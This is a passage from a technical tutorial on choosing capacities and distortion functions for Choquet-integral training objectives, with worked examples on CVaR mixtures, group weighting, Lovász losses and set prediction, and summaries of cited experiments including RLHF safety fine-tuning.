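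Conversely, quasi-sums generally violate comonotonic additivity. With u(x) = x², the profiles (1, 0) and (1, 1) score 1 and 1.41, but their sum, (2, 1), scores 2.24 rather than 2.41. Only the ordinary sum satisfies both conditions, and dividing it by n gives the mean. Averaging the values u(ℓᵢ) instead of adding them gives a normalised rule, such as exponential tilting. These rules also violate comonotonic additivity unless u is linear.

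A quasi-sum suits a stream of predictions, because the learner can update a running total with each new loss without sorting the earlier ones. But when some items fail completely, with a loss of 1, and the rest have no loss, a quasi-sum depends only on how many failed. A capacity can also take account of which ones failed, which matters when the items are a fixed list of groups, hospitals or cameras.

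## Choosing a capacity that depends only on the share of losses that are high

When it matters how many items fail but not which ones, a designer can replace the 2ⁿ values of a capacity with a single curve. Let P(S) be the share of items that are in the set S. If φ is a distortion function, meaning an increasing function from [0,1] to [0,1] with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, then μ(S) = φ(P(S)) is a capacity. If φ(0.2) = 0.36, for example, failing completely on a fifth of the items is 36% as bad as failing completely on all of them.

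The name comes from insurance. Fröhlich and Williamson explain that an insurer who charged only the expected claim would make no profit and could go bankrupt if the probabilities were wrong. Insurers can instead raise the probabilities of large claims before computing the expectation, and φ specifies by how much.

### From the distortion function to rank weights

The k items with the largest losses make up a share k/n of all items, so their capacity is φ(k/n). The weight on the k-th largest loss is the rise in the capacity when its item joins:

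wₖ = φ(k/n) − φ((k−1)/n)

Take five items with losses of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and let φ(t) = 1 − (1−t)². At shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, φ equals 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 and 1. The weights are the differences between these values, and the Choquet integral is

2.0 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.92

The table compares this choice with three others on the same losses.

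| Aggregation | φ(t) | Weights, largest loss first | Slope of φ at 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| CVaR at level 0.6 | min(2.5t, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Equal mixture of mean and CVaR | half of each | 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1−t)² | 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12, 0.04 | 2 | 0.92 |

The four rows differ in how they weight high losses. Under the mean, reducing any item's loss by 0.1 lowers the objective by the same amount. Under CVaR at level 0.6, only the two worst items count, so the losses of the other three could all rise to 0.4 without changing the objective. The mixture gives each of the two worst items three and a half times as much weight as each of the others, but reducing any item's loss still lowers the objective. Under the quadratic φ, the weight falls steadily from the worst item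 to the best. This objective is MaxVar from the last section, the expected value of the larger loss in two random draws.

All four are ordered weighted averages, meaning weighted sums of sorted numbers with fixed non-negative weights that add up to 1. Any such list of weights defines a capacity that depends only on the number of items in a set. Unlike a list of five weights, which covers only five items, φ supplies weights for any number of items. If we duplicate each of the five items, the quadratic φ gives the two largest losses weights of 0.19 and 0.17, which again add up to 0.36, and the result is still 0.92.

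P can also be non-uniform. If the items are groups and P is each group's share of the data, a group with 5% of the data gets a weight of φ(0.05) when its loss is the highest, which is 0.0975 for the quadratic φ.

### Why φ should be concave

A spectral risk measure gives larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones. The weight wₖ is how much φ rises over the k-th interval of length 1/n, so this condition holds for every n exactly when φ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Concavity also makes the capacity submodular, because adding an item to a set with share p raises the capacity by φ(p + 1/n) − φ(p), which never increases with p when φ is concave. As with any submodular capacity, the objective is then convex and equals a worst case over the core.

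Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved the corresponding result for financial portfolios. A risk measure is coherent if it is monotone and sub-additive, scales in proportion to the losses, and rises by c when every loss rises by c. A weighted average of sorted outcomes is coherent if and only if the weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. A quantile below the maximum fails this test because it puts all its weight on one rank and none on the worse outcomes.

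### CVaRs as building blocks

CVaR at level α, whose distortion function is min(t/(1−α), 1), is the average of the k largest losses when k = (1−α)n is a whole number. It also has a formula that involves no sorting:

CVaR_α(ℓ) = min over c of { c + (1/(1−α)) · mean of max(ℓᵢ − c, 0) }

In the example with α = 0.6, c = 0.4 gives the minimum. Only the loss of 2.0 exceeds 0.4, by 1.6, so the mean excess is 0.32 and the minimum is 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.32 = 1.2.

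Every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs. To find the mixture, cut the rank weights into layers, as the earlier sections did with losses. Under the quadratic φ, all five items have a weight of at least 0.04. The four worst have a further 0.08, the three worst another 0.08 on top of that, and so on up to the single worst. A layer that gives equal weight to the k largest losses is a multiple of their average, which is a CVaR. Writing Tₖ for that average and setting wₙ₊₁ = 0,

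Σₖ wₖℓₖ = Σₖ k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁) · Tₖ

The numbers k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁) are the shares of the mixture. They always sum to 1, and they are non-negative because the weights never rise as the losses get smaller.

| Losses averaged | CVaR level | CVaR | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 | 0.8 | 2.000 | 0.08 |
| Worst 2 | 0.6 | 1.200 | 0.16 |
| Worst 3 | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.24 |
| Worst 4 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.32 |
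| All 5 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.20 |

Multiplying each CVaR by its weight and adding the results gives 0.92 again. So a designer can specify caution either by drawing φ or by choosing the weight of each tail average.

Combining CVaRs can also give coherent risk measures that are not Choquet integrals. Kusuoka proved, and Fröhlich and Williamson rederive, that any coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses is the maximum over some set of CVaR mixtures. For example, the Dutch risk measure is the maximum of β · mean + (1−β) · CVaR_β over all β between 0 and 1. On the five losses it equals 0.88, reached at β = 0.8. It is not spectral because the maximizing β can change with the sizes of the losses.

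### Rare, large losses and the slope near zero

The weight on the single largest of n losses is φ(1/n). For large n this is roughly φ′(0)/n, where φ′(0) is the slope of φ at zero. The mean gives the same loss a weight of 1/n, so the objective weights the rarest and largest losses about φ′(0) times as heavily as the mean does. If the loss of 2.0 in the example rises to 10, the mean goes up by 1.6, the quadratic objective by 2.88 and CVaR at level 0.6 by 4.

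For CVaR at level α, the slope of φ at zero is 1/(1−α), which is 10 at level 0.9 and 100 at level 0.99. Some concave functions are infinitely steep at zero. With φ(t) = √t and 10,000 items, the worst item gets 1% of the weight, which is 100 times its weight in the mean. Under the quadratic φ, it gets 0.02%. The multiple under √t grows with the number of items, which is a reason to avoid such functions when the items are individual examples, because the largest loss may come from a wrong label.

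A finite slope at zero also bounds the objective. A concave φ lies below its tangent at zero, so φ(t) ≤ φ′(0) · t, and for non-negative losses the objective is at most φ′(0) times the mean. In the example, the quadratic objective could not exceed 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that no such constant exists when the slope is infinite, and conclude that the most essential theoretical differences between these risk measures are in how they treat the tail. They add that measures that are equivalent in theory can still differ in practice. For example, CVaR at level 0.99 has a finite slope, but training on it is clearly different from training on the mean.

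### Four decisions, in order

Before drawing any curve, a designer has to choose whether to rank individual examples or groups. Ranking individual examples requires no group labels. Fröhlich and Williamson find this attractive when the relevant subgroups are unknown or when a regulator forbids decisions based on dividing people into subgroups. They give the example of a self-driving car trained mostly on images without snow. The few snowy images will tend to have high losses, and so get more weight, even if nobody has labelled them. Ranking groups is better when the designer already knows which disparities matter, for example between common and rare species in a collection of wildlife photographs, but it makes examples within a group interchangeable.

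The number of items also limits how much the shape of φ matters. With two equally weighted groups, the only value to choose is φ(0.5), the weight on the worse group, so an elaborate curve has no benefit.

The designer must next choose the tail share, 1−α. CVaR at level α is the worst expected loss over all distributions that give no item more than 1/(1−α) times its original weight. A designer can therefore use evidence about possible shifts in the data to justify the level. If some kinds of example could be up to twice as common in use as in the training data, level 0.5 covers that shift. Level 0.9 covers a tenfold increase, but it also covers many shifts that will never happen, and it leaves only a tenth of the sample for estimating the objective.

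After that comes β, the weight kept on the mean in the objective

β · mean + (1−β) · CVaR_α

Pure CVaR gives no weight to the better items, and Acerbi notes that no choice of level will satisfy an investor who wants to distinguish portfolios that differ only outside the tail. A positive β fixes this. The last section's objection about partial failures does not apply to this objective either. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, in a continuous population, each φ in this family belongs to only one coherent risk measure that depends on the distribution alone. A designer who wants such a measure and agrees with its scores for complete failures must therefore accept its scores for partial failures too.

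The designer can usually choose the detailed shape of φ last. On the five losses, the equal mixture gives 0.90 and the quadratic φ gives 0.92, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters more when the designer cares how losses are spread within the tail. For example, losses of 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same mean (0.6) and the same CVaR at level 0.6 (1.2) as the original five, so the mixture is again 0.90. The quadratic objective drops from 0.92 to 0.84, because it treats one very bad loss as worse than two moderately bad ones.

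The mixture of mean and CVaR is probably the best starting point for most projects. Its two parameters have clear meanings, and Fröhlich and Williamson report virtually no computational overhead when computing it on a full dataset. A smooth φ makes sense if there is no reason to choose a particular tail share, or if very bad losses should count for more than the moderately bad ones ranked just below them. The family φ(t) = 1 − (1−t)ᵐ is easy to explain because, for a whole number m, the objective is the expected largest loss among m random draws. The slope of φ at zero is m.

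### Curves for comparing loss profiles

A test-set average cannot show whether a cautious objective has worked. Fröhlich and Williamson propose plotting CVaR_α against α. This curve starts at the mean and rises towards the maximum. For the five losses, its values are 0.6, 0.725, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 at α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

If one model's curve lies below another's at every level, every spectral risk measure is lower for that model, since each measure is a weighted average of values on the curve. The choice of φ affects which model ranks better only if the curves cross. A model with a loss of 0.7 on every item has a flat curve, which crosses the curve of the five losses at a level of about 0.17. The mean is lower for the model with the five losses, and CVaR at any level above about 0.17 is lower for the model with constant loss.

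The Lorenz curve comes from the study of economic inequality. For losses, it plots the share of the total loss that falls on the fraction q of items with the smallest losses, against q. In the example, the best 80% of items account for a third of the total loss. If all losses were equal, the curve would be a diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 when all losses are equal and approaches 1 when one item among many has all the loss. For the five losses in the example, it is 0.533.

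For the quadratic φ, the objective always equals the mean loss times one plus the Gini coefficient. Here that is 0.6 × 1.533 = 0.92. Training on this objective therefore penalises inequality among the losses in proportion to their mean.

The Gini coefficient would be a bad objective by itself. Adding 1 to each of the five losses makes every item worse but lowers the coefficient from 0.533 to 0.2. Fröhlich and Williamson prefer CVaR curves because Lorenz curves and Gini coefficients discard the absolute level of the losses.

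### Experiments with small models

Fröhlich and Williamson compared the mean with CVaR at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and with mixtures of the mean and CVaR at level 0.7 in which β ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They chose simple models and trained on the full dataset at every step because small batches give unreliable estimates of tail-sensitive objectives.

The first task was compression, with the objective applied to individual examples. A linear model reduced each example to a short list of numbers and reconstructed it from them, and the loss was the squared reconstruction error. On MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, the model kept 50 numbers per image and was trained on 6,000 images and tested on 54,000. On Adult, a set of census records with 14 attributes per person, it kept 5 numbers per record and was trained on 10,000 records and tested on 38,842. Each experiment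 was run 25 times, with a new random split each time.

Cautious objectives reduced the tail losses on test data. Moderate settings barely raised the average loss, but CVaR at level 0.8 clearly raised it. Inequality fell steadily as the objectives became more cautious. In the plots, moving from the mean to CVaR at level 0.8 lowers the Gini coefficient from roughly 0.22 to 0.14 on MNIST and from roughly 0.50 to 0.35 on Adult.

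Two further experiments, with 50 runs each, ranked groups. One classified digits with logistic regression. The most common class had 5,000 training images and the rarest had 826, while the test classes were roughly balanced. The rare digits were chosen at random in each run. The cautious objectives made accuracy more equal across the ten classes and raised the average class accuracy, but only slightly, since all the plotted accuracies lie between 88% and 91%.

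This gain is consistent with the usual trade-off, because training on the mean minimises average loss on the imbalanced data, whereas the test counted all classes about equally. Part of the gain may come simply from giving rare classes more weight. An ordinary average with equal class weights would be the natural way to check this, but the comparison did not include one.

The other experiment predicted the quality scores of red and white wines, using a network with one hidden layer of 24 units. Although the training set had 1,279 wines of each colour, predictions were worse for white wines. The cautious objectives narrowed the gap and slightly raised the average error. With only two equally weighted groups, these objectives differ only in how much weight they put on the worse group. CVaR at levels 0.6 and 0.8 puts all the weight on that group, so both are equivalent to group DRO. The wine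 results are therefore evidence about how much to favour the worse group, but not about which shape of φ to choose.

### Results on language models

Two 2026 papers test similar weightings on language models during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write responses that a learned scoring model rates highly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of models fine-tuned at different fixed CVaR levels. The items are the possible responses to a prompt, and training maximises the average score of the lowest-scoring share. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over five random seeds. Higher scores are better.

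| Task | Score on worst 20%: trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Score on worst 80%: trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the tail on all three tasks. It also improved the broader score on the two safety tasks, but lowered it for film reviews. The film review results have standard deviations of about 0.25 across seeds, so the gain in the tail and the smaller drop in the broader score are both uncertain. The result for harmful answers is much more certain, because the difference is 2.9 and the standard deviations are about 0.2.

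*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, to be helpful under a constraint on harm. The constraint measures how far the model's harm scores fall below those of a reference model at each quantile, and a weighting function determines how much each quantile counts. The paper's "linear" weighting corresponds to the quadratic φ. Because the weights are in the constraint rather than in the main objective, the results are only indirect evidence about Choquet objectives.

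With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% for a baseline that constrained only the expected harm. CVaR weighting lowered harm in the tail but raised the average harm score, and the scoring model rated the responses as less helpful than the baseline's. Equal weights on all quantiles gave 92% safe responses, with a standard deviation of 5 points over three seeds. Equal weighting is a better comparison for judging the CVaR weights, because the baseline also differs in its training method.

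Smoother weightings seem to offer a better compromise. An exponential weighting, which emphasises the tail but keeps some weight on every quantile, produced 96% safe responses, with about the same helpfulness as the baseline and no clear increase in average harm. The linear weighting produced 94% safe responses, with lower helpfulness and no measurable reduction in its own weighted risk. These results are a good reason to try several shapes, but three seeds are too few to rank them.

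### No objective rule for choosing φ

The experiments show what a designer gives up at different levels of caution, but not how much a designer should give up. Acerbi concluded that purely financial arguments do not single out any spectral risk measure, and that φ expresses an investor's own attitude to risk. Fröhlich and Williamson extend this to ethics. If the items are people, φ(t) is how bad it is to impose a loss of 1 on a share t of the population and no loss on the rest. They associate the mean with the economist John Harsanyi, who defended average utility, and the maximum with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the position of the worst-off.

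Two designers who disagree about the risk measure could combine their choices, but they would then have to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose one wants the mean and the other wants CVaR at level 0.6. If the model fails completely on a fifth of the items, their scores are 0.2 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.32, and someone could also defend taking the larger or the smaller score. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for a broad class of combination rules, the combined φ(t) depends only on the two original values at t, through a function that characterises the rule. The possible functions are as varied as the possible choices of φ, so picking a rule is as open a decision as picking a risk measure.

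This result applies only to settling a disagreement by formula. Evidence about likely shifts in the data can still support one tail share over another, so some choices of φ may be more reasonable than others for a given task. Any rule in this class gives a value of φ(t) between the two designers' values, so it keeps their value wherever they agree.

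## Choosing a capacity that depends on which groups or items fail

With a distortion function, only the size of the failing set matters. If three groups have equal shares, failing on any two of them gives a loss of φ(2/3). This can be too crude. Suppose A and B are two similar kinds of image noise and C is motion blur. A classifier that fails on A and B probably has one weakness, while one that fails on A and C probably has two. A capacity that depends on which groups fail can assign a larger loss to the second pattern.

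### One failure or two

Suppose each group has a weight of 0.5 on its own, with μ(AB) = 0.6, μ(AC) = μ(BC) = 0.9 and μ(ABC) = 1. If the model has already failed on A, also failing on B adds only 0.1 to the combined loss, while also failing on C adds 0.4.

In the first section's example, each single group also had a capacity of 0.5, but every pair had 0.8, the average of the three new pair values. The table compares the two capacities.

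| Losses of A, B, C | Order | New weights in that order | New capacity | Every pair 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | A, C, B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A rule that weights losses by rank gives the same value in both rows because the sorted losses are the same. Unequal group shares do not solve the problem if φ is concave. For two groups with different shares to both have weight 0.5, φ would have to be flat between those shares. A concave increasing function stays flat once it becomes flat, so φ would stay at 0.5 and never reach 1.

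Fixed group weights also fail, because they would have to satisfy w_A + w_B = 0.6, w_A + w_C = 0.9 and w_B + w_C = 0.9. Adding the three equations gives 2(w_A + w_B + w_C) = 2.4, so the weights would sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

The new capacity is submodular because two groups never add more weight together than the sum of what they add separately. The weights of A and B sum to 1.0, and their union weighs 0.6. On top of C, they add 0.4 each but only 0.5 together. The weights of A and C also sum to 1.0, and their union weighs 0.9. On top of B, A adds 0.1 and C adds 0.4, and together they add 0.5. B and C give the same numbers as A and C. The objective is therefore convex and equals the worst-case expected loss over the core, where C has probability between 0.4 and 0.5 and A and B each have at least 0.1. So the objective guards against large shifts between the two kinds of noise (A and B) but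 only small shifts between noise and blur (C).

In the first row of the table, C has the smallest loss but a weight of 0.4, while B has a larger loss and a weight of 0.1. Lowering C's loss by 0.1 therefore lowers the objective four times as much as lowering B's by the same amount, which a designer might not expect. This is reasonable if B mostly repeats the evidence from A, but much harder to defend if A and B are groups of people, because errors on B harm the people in B whether or not the model also fails on A.

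### Building a capacity from shared consequences

One way to build such a capacity is to list the consequences of failure, give each a size, and note which groups would trigger it. The capacity of a set of groups is the total size of the consequences that at least one of them triggers. Bach (2025) calls these functions set-covers in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs*. Their Choquet integral is the sum, over all consequences, of the consequence's size times the largest loss among the groups that trigger it.

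The example has this form:

0.1·ℓ_A + 0.1·ℓ_B + 0.4·ℓ_C + 0.3·max(ℓ_A, ℓ_B) + 0.1·max(ℓ_A, ℓ_B, ℓ_C)

The first three terms are costs specific to each group. The 0.3 could be the cost of fixing how the model handles noise, which would be necessary if it failed on A or B. The final 0.1 could be the cost of a release delay, which any failure would cause. For losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.54, as before.

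A set-cover is always submodular, because a group cannot trigger a consequence that other groups have already triggered, so the designer doesn't have to check any inequalities. But not every submodular capacity is a set-cover. For example, the average of the two largest of three losses comes from a submodular capacity, but writing it as a sum of maxima requires a weight of −0.5 on the maximum of all three, and a set-cover cannot have negative weights.

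A similar recipe sets μ(S) to the cost of the cheapest combination of repairs that fixes every group in S. Bach notes that functions of this kind are typically not submodular. For example, suppose there are three groups and three repairs of equal cost, each of which fixes a different pair of groups. One repair is enough for any single group or pair, but fixing all three groups takes two. After scaling, every single group and every pair has a capacity of 0.5, and the full set has a capacity of 1. This is the capacity that failed the submodularity test in the first section.

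### Reading a capacity

A list of capacity values does not show directly how failures overlap. The Möbius transform m separates out what each combination of groups contributes beyond its parts. It is the function for which

μ(S) = sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S

For a single group, m equals μ. For a pair, m(AB) = μ(AB) − μ(A) − μ(B), which is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 in the example. Angilella, Corrente and Greco (2013), in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model*, give the general formula,

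m(S) = sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · μ(T) over all subsets T of S

and the matching form of the integral, in which each m(T) multiplies the smallest loss in T. For losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the single groups contribute 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The pair AB contributes −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20, and AC and BC contribute −0.01 each. The triple contributes 0.01, which brings the total to 0.54.

The Shapley value summarises a group's importance as the average amount it adds to the capacity when groups join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Group A adds 0.5 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.1 when it follows B alone, 0.4 when it follows C alone, and 0.1 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.7/6 = 0.283. The value for C is 0.433, and the three values always sum to 1.

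The interaction index does the same for a pair. It subtracts the sum of what the two groups add separately from what they add jointly, and averages this difference over the possible sets of groups that have already joined. For A and B, the difference is −0.4 when no group has joined and −0.3 when C has, so the index is −0.35.

| Set | Capacity | Möbius transform | Shapley value or interaction index |
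|---|---|---|---|
| A (same for B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.283 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| AB | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.35 |
| AC (same for BC) | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| ABC | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each of the three groups has the same capacity on its own, but C has the highest Shapley value, and so matters most overall, because its failure overlaps least with the others.

A group's weight in training can differ from its Shapley value. Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues point out in *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning* that an input's Shapley value equals the average slope of the integral with respect to that input if the inputs are spread uniformly over all combinations of values from 0 to 1. Real losses are rarely spread this way. For example, if A always has the largest loss and C the smallest, B's weight is always 0.1, although its Shapley value is 0.283. Someone auditing an objective should therefore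 also compute each group's average weight over loss profiles from real models.

The sign of an interaction also needs care, because most of the literature combines desirable criteria rather than losses. Angilella and colleagues give the example of a sports car buyer. Maximum speed and acceleration interact negatively because they are redundant, since fast cars usually accelerate well. High speed and a low price interact positively because they are worth more together than separately. For losses, a negative interaction means that two failures overlap, and a positive one means that together they are worse than the sum of their separate losses.

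Positive interactions are sometimes appropriate. For example, it may be harmless for a main sensor or its backup to fail alone, but disastrous for both to fail. But a submodular capacity has no positive interaction between any two groups, so including this one makes the objective non-convex. It may be better to add a separate item to the loss profile, such as the average loss on cases where both sensors fail. The designer can then give that item a large weight while keeping the capacity submodular.

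A capacity can have no positive interaction index and still not be submodular, because each index is an average. For example, if there are three groups, and every single group and every pair has a capacity of 0.6, each pair has an index of −0.1. But the capacity is not submodular, because adding a second group increases it by nothing and adding the third increases it by 0.4.

### Keeping only pairwise interactions

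With ten groups, a general capacity has 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 free values. The usual simplification is a 2-additive capacity, whose Möbius transform is zero for every set of three or more groups. It has one coefficient for each of the 10 groups and each of the 45 pairs, and these must sum to 1, so 54 are free. For the 64 groups in the supplementary experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, a general capacity has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ free values, and a 2-additive one has 2,079.

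A 2-additive Choquet integral is a weighted average of single inputs, pairwise minima and pairwise maxima, as *CHOQOLATE* explains in its work on image concepts. For a convex objective, the minima have to go. What remains is

Σᵢ aᵢ·ℓᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢⱼ·max(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where all the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Every choice of such weights gives a submodular 2-additive capacity, and every submodular 2-additive capacity has this form. The numbers are also easy to interpret. The interaction index of a pair is −cᵢⱼ, and the Shapley value of a group is aᵢ plus half the weights of its pairs.

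The running example is not quite 2-additive, since m(ABC) = 0.1. Lowering μ(C) from 0.5 to 0.4 makes it so without changing any pair value:

0.1·ℓ_A + 0.1·ℓ_B + 0.4·ℓ_C + 0.4·max(ℓ_A, ℓ_B)

The restriction is more serious with many groups. The capacity of a single group is aᵢ plus the full weights of all its pairs. Adding these capacities over the groups counts each aᵢ once and each cᵢⱼ twice, so the total cannot exceed 2. With ten groups, the average capacity of a single group is at most 0.2, compared with 1 under group DRO. A submodular 2-additive objective over many groups therefore cannot give a large weight to every group that might fail alone.

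A designer who wants more caution can mix in the maximum over all groups. With a weight of 0.3 on the maximum and 0.7 on the pairwise part, the limit for the average single group rises from 0.2 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The mixture adds one parameter and keeps the objective convex. For most projects with more than a handful of groups, it is probably a better starting point than the pairwise form alone.

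Some evidence suggests that pairwise interactions are often enough when the integral combines features. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a relaxed version of the integral, which need not be monotone, to predict disease from clinical features. On eight public biomedical datasets, a model with only pairwise interactions and a penalty on large coefficients gave the best compromise between accuracy and robustness to noise. The paper also uses the relaxed integral to distinguish patients with a rare immune disorder from matched controls in a cohort of 222 people. Interactions between symptoms may have little in common with overlaps between failures, so this is weak support for considering only pairwise interactions when combining losses.

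### Capacities taken from an evaluation metric

Sometimes a field's standard metric already supplies a capacity. In image segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and researchers often score the result with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). For one class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted region and the true region, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the true region has f pixels, and the model misses a of them and wrongly adds b others, then one minus the Jaccard index is

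(a + b) / (f + b)

The Jaccard loss is a capacity on sets of wrong pixels. It is 0 when no pixel is wrong and 1 when every pixel is wrong, and an extra mistake never lowers it. Its value depends on which pixels are wrong, because missed pixels and wrongly added ones count differently. In a ten-pixel image with a four-pixel object, the loss is 1/4 for one missed pixel and 1/5 for one added pixel. It is 1/2 for two missed pixels and 1/3 for two added ones. If the object had 400 pixels, the loss for one missed pixel would be just 1/400, so the Jaccard loss gives small objects much more weight than an average over pixels does.

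The metric is defined only for pixels that are fully right or fully wrong. A network produces graded scores, so training needs a value for partial errors too, and the Choquet integral provides one. Researchers in optimisation call it the Lovász extension. Yu and Blaschko used it to construct a training loss in *The Lovász Hinge* (2015). They proved that this loss is convex if the original loss is submodular and increasing, as the Jaccard loss is.

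Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2017), in *The Lovász-Softmax loss*, adapted this idea to neural networks with many classes. For each class:

1. Compute an error for each pixel. This is one minus the predicted probability of the class if the pixel belongs to it, and the predicted probability if it does not.
2. Sort the errors from largest to smallest.
3. Weight each error by the rise in the Jaccard loss when its pixel joins the set of wrong pixels, and add up.

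The training loss is the average over classes. The Lovász hinge is for two-class problems and differs in the first step, where it measures error with a hinge loss. This loss is zero once the model gives the right answer by a sufficient margin.

Suppose the ten-pixel image has an added pixel with an error of 0.8, two object pixels with errors of 0.6 and 0.3, and no other errors. The Jaccard loss of the growing set is 1/5, then 2/5, then 3/5, so each error has a weight of 0.2 and the total is 0.34. If the errors of 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, the weights would be 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2, from the largest error to the smallest, and the total would be 0.35. The mean error is 0.17 in both cases.

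In the original experiments, the new losses improved the metric they were designed for. Berman and colleagues first trained networks on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, to separate one kind from the background. The average IoU per image was 80.5% with the Lovász hinge and 77.1% with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With all classes at once, the mean IoU on the official test set was 79.00% with Lovász-softmax and 76.44% with cross-entropy. However, the Lovász-softmax model was also trained for longer, with a sampling scheme that made every class appear regularly. Cross-entropy with the same sampling scheme reached 78.05%, so much of the gain did not come from the loss.

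On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, fine-tuning a small network with Lovász-softmax raised its IoU over classes from 58.3% to 63.1%. Further training with the original loss barely changed validation performance, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. But a differently weighted IoU over broader categories fell from 64.0% to 61.1%.

The capacity also has to match the set of items on which the metric is computed. The official Pascal VOC score counts intersections and unions over the whole dataset, whereas a training step uses only a few images, and averaging their ratios generally gives a different result from dividing the totals. Berman and colleagues found that training on the IoU of single images or batches generally gave a worse dataset score than training with cross-entropy. One cause was that a single pixel wrongly assigned to a class absent from an image raises that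 class's loss from 0 to 1. They solved this problem by averaging only over classes present in the batch.

A convex loss does not necessarily lead to the best predictions for the metric. *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2019) proves that the Lovász hinge is inconsistent, meaning that a model can minimise the expected value of the hinge without minimising that of the original loss. More data would not remove this mismatch, so a designer who uses a Lovász loss should still select models with the metric itself.

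### Measuring the size of a predicted set

Bach recently used the same construction to train models that answer with a set of candidate labels instead of a single label. A good set is small but likely to contain the right answer. The items are the candidate labels, and the function V that measures the size of a set serves as the capacity. The Choquet integral combines the model's scores for the labels of one example, and training still averages the resulting loss over examples.

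For a fixed penalty λ on leaving out the right answer, the cost of a set is its size V, plus λ if the right answer is missing. The model gives every label a score, and the set for penalty λ contains the labels with scores of at least −λ. Adding up the cost over all values of λ gives, apart from a constant,

Choquet integral of the scores with respect to V + ½ · (score of the right label)²

This loss is convex if V is submodular, and one trained model gives the sets for every λ. Suppose four labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and V is the share of the labels in the set. Each label then adds 0.25 to V, which is worthwhile if the label's probability times λ is at least 0.25. The best scores are −0.5, −1, −2 and −2, so the set for λ = 1 contains the first two labels.

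When the answers are numbers, V can also depend on which values are in the set. Suppose each value covers everything within 0.5 of it, and V is the total length covered. Then {2, 2.1} has size 1.1 and {2, 8} has size 2, so nearby values count as almost one answer and distant values as two, just as A and B count as almost one failure in the example above. Bach's plots show that this kind of size function favours connected sets with fewer holes.

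At one extreme, V gives every non-empty set the same size. The best scores are then equal for all labels, so the model learns nothing. Less extreme choices helped in Bach's experiments, particularly when the model was too simple for the data. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the comparison with standard methods was mixed. On a problem with 24 classes, ordinary softmax regression did better than the new loss with V proportional to the number of labels.

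### Putting losses on a common scale

The weights in a Choquet integral depend on which loss is larger, so the losses must be comparable. According to Bouyssou and colleagues, the same value, say 0.5, must mean the same thing for every input. Angilella and colleagues note that this is demanding for a car buyer, who would have to judge whether a top speed of 200 km/h is as valuable as a price of €35,000.

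The choice of scale also limits what any capacity can express. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with four students:

| Subject | Student E | Student F | Student G | Student H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 16 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Mathematics | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Language | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

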